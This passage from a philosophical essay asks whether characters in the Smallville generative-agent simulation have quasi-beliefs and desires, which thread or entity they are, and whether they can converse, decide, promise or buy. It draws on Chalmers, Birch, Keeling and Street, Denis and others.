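Searle would reject the first step for the same reason he denied that beer cans could be thirsty. Someone who accepts it can still doubt that the entries play the whole role of a belief. Tom, another character, was unsure whether there would be a Valentine's Day party, but remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. The program had retrieved his memory of the planned discussion but not his memory of hearing about the party. People forget things too, but someone who believes he has an appointment at a party normally infers that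 the party will happen. The four guests who wanted to come but didn't plan to are a similar case, since a desire that never reaches a character's plans has little effect on what he does. So the characters seem to have something like beliefs and desires, with fewer connections among them than a person's have.

A character's goals are also easy to replace. When a user spoke to John as his "inner voice" and told him that he was going to run for mayor, John decided to run and told his wife and son. His ambition was shallow by human standards, but that doesn't show he lacked one, because he then acted on it.

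### Chalmers on what we talk to

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, tries to describe these systems without first settling whether they have minds. He says a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and he defines quasi-desires the same way. Some philosophers think this is all there is to believing something. Chalmers uses it only to define a new term, and he admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of a flat. A blog post, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), objects that even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have quasi-desires. This is true, but the term can still be useful in a discussion that doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are real.

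Chalmers then asks which thing has the quasi-beliefs, and considers four candidates:

- The model is a set of numbers, which do nothing until a computer runs them.
- A particular piece of hardware handles many users at once, and a conversation can move from one machine to another.
- A virtual instance is one running copy of the model that several machines carry out in turn. But a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
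- A thread is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far. Each step therefore has something like a memory of the one before.

He chooses the thread, and the forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* illustrates the idea with his example of an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world even though the customer has only one cart. The post calls such things virtual and contrasts them with fictional ones like Frodo, who never answers a reader the way a chatbot answers its user.

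The philosopher Jonathan Birch draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He considers the lasting companion an illusion, because a conversation with ten exchanges might pass through ten data centres connected only by a written record. Keeling and Street reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) that the character is a pattern in the exchange between user and model, much as a glider is a pattern in a grid, and can survive a change of machine. They adopt Dennett's view that a pattern is real if it can be described more briefly than by listing every part. A character would then have a mind if crediting it with beliefs and desires were the best way to predict the conversation.

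That standard excludes some characters. Keeling and Street imagine Roberta and Callum playing *Dungeons & Dragons* as a ruthless queen and her bard. We could predict the game by assuming that the queen hates interruptions, but we would do better to think about what Roberta and Callum want, so the game involves two minds, not four. No player controls John Lin. To predict his question in the garden, we need to know what is in his file, and thinking about what the language model wants would not help. So John seems to meet their standard better than the queen does, if the standard applies to a town where the characters mostly talk to one another and not to a user.

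Chalmers's account needs a small change to fit Smallville. When John and Eddy talk, two characters share one conversation, so the conversation can't distinguish them. Each step also receives only the entries that the program retrieves from a character's history. The natural change is to let each memory file define a thread. John would then be a quasi-agent and a virtual entity, and a world made of text would be no obstacle, since Chalmers already counts virtual objects as real.

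*Role playing vs self modelling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to treat some characters differently from others. A language model playing John F. Kennedy cannot phone his wife or sign a cheque, so it will soon find that "reality doesn't play along". A model playing an AI assistant has users to help and programs to run, as the role says it should. By this standard, John Lin is closer to the assistant than to Kennedy, because the town gives him a shop to open and a son who answers him. The town's engineers could also build a simulated White House for Kennedy, so the difference depends on whether a character's description fits its surroundings, simulated or not.

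### Promising, deciding and buying

Denis argues that, unlike a storm, some activities take place whenever something carries out their operations. Multiplication and chess are examples, and he thinks conversation is another. Conversation consists of addressing someone, responding, taking up what the other has said, objecting and revising. A chatbot does these things, whereas a book stays the same however much its reader objects. Denis doesn't conclude that the chatbot understands anything or that what it says is true.

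If Denis is right, John and Eddy really converse, although neither has a mouth and there is no garden. John's question changes what Eddy says, and Eddy's answer goes into John's memory. But Denis was writing about conversations that include a human being, who can find meaning in the words. When both sides are characters, a critic could say that text is only passing between two files. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and has meaning only within a game of make-believe. On that view, these effects still occur, but the exchange is a conversation only for someone who reads the transcript.

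Deciding passes Denis's test more easily, because it doesn't require understanding words. In a modest sense, to decide is to select one course of action over others in response to the situation and then be guided by that selection. John's controller does both when it chooses to speak to Eddy and rewrites John's plan. If deciding also requires conscious deliberation, these operations are not enough, whether they happen in the town or in a robot.

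It is harder to say whether a character can make a promise. Isabella asks her friend Maria to help decorate the café, and Maria agrees. The program can store the agreement in both files, Isabella can rely on it, and it can affect Maria's plans. But a promise also obligates the person who makes it. Denis cites the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a practice in which people hold one another to what they have said. Denis concludes that a reply worded as a promise need not be a commitment, because the system is not a subject who can bear responsibility for it.

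A programmer could supply part of what is missing by making characters record broken promises and refuse to help anyone who had broken one. Maria would then have something to lose by staying at home, and the town would have a working practice of promising, with rules like those of chess. She would owe Isabella something if an obligation is only a position within such a practice. But if an obligation requires someone it would be fair to blame, the practice is not enough, and most people would hesitate to blame Maria.

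Buying depends most on what lies outside the character. When a character in Smallville buys groceries, the program stores a sentence describing the purchase. The town's server tracks where characters are and what they are doing, but Park and colleagues describe no record of money or ownership, so the purchase changes even less than the simulated trader's sale, which changed two balances. Adding such records would create purchases that the other characters had to respect, like payments in a board game. For a purchase to count outside the town, someone would have to connect the character to a real shop and a real bank account. Isabella could then order flour for her imaginary café, and the shop would deliver it to the user. Her controller would have selected the flour, but the user would own it and have to pay for it.
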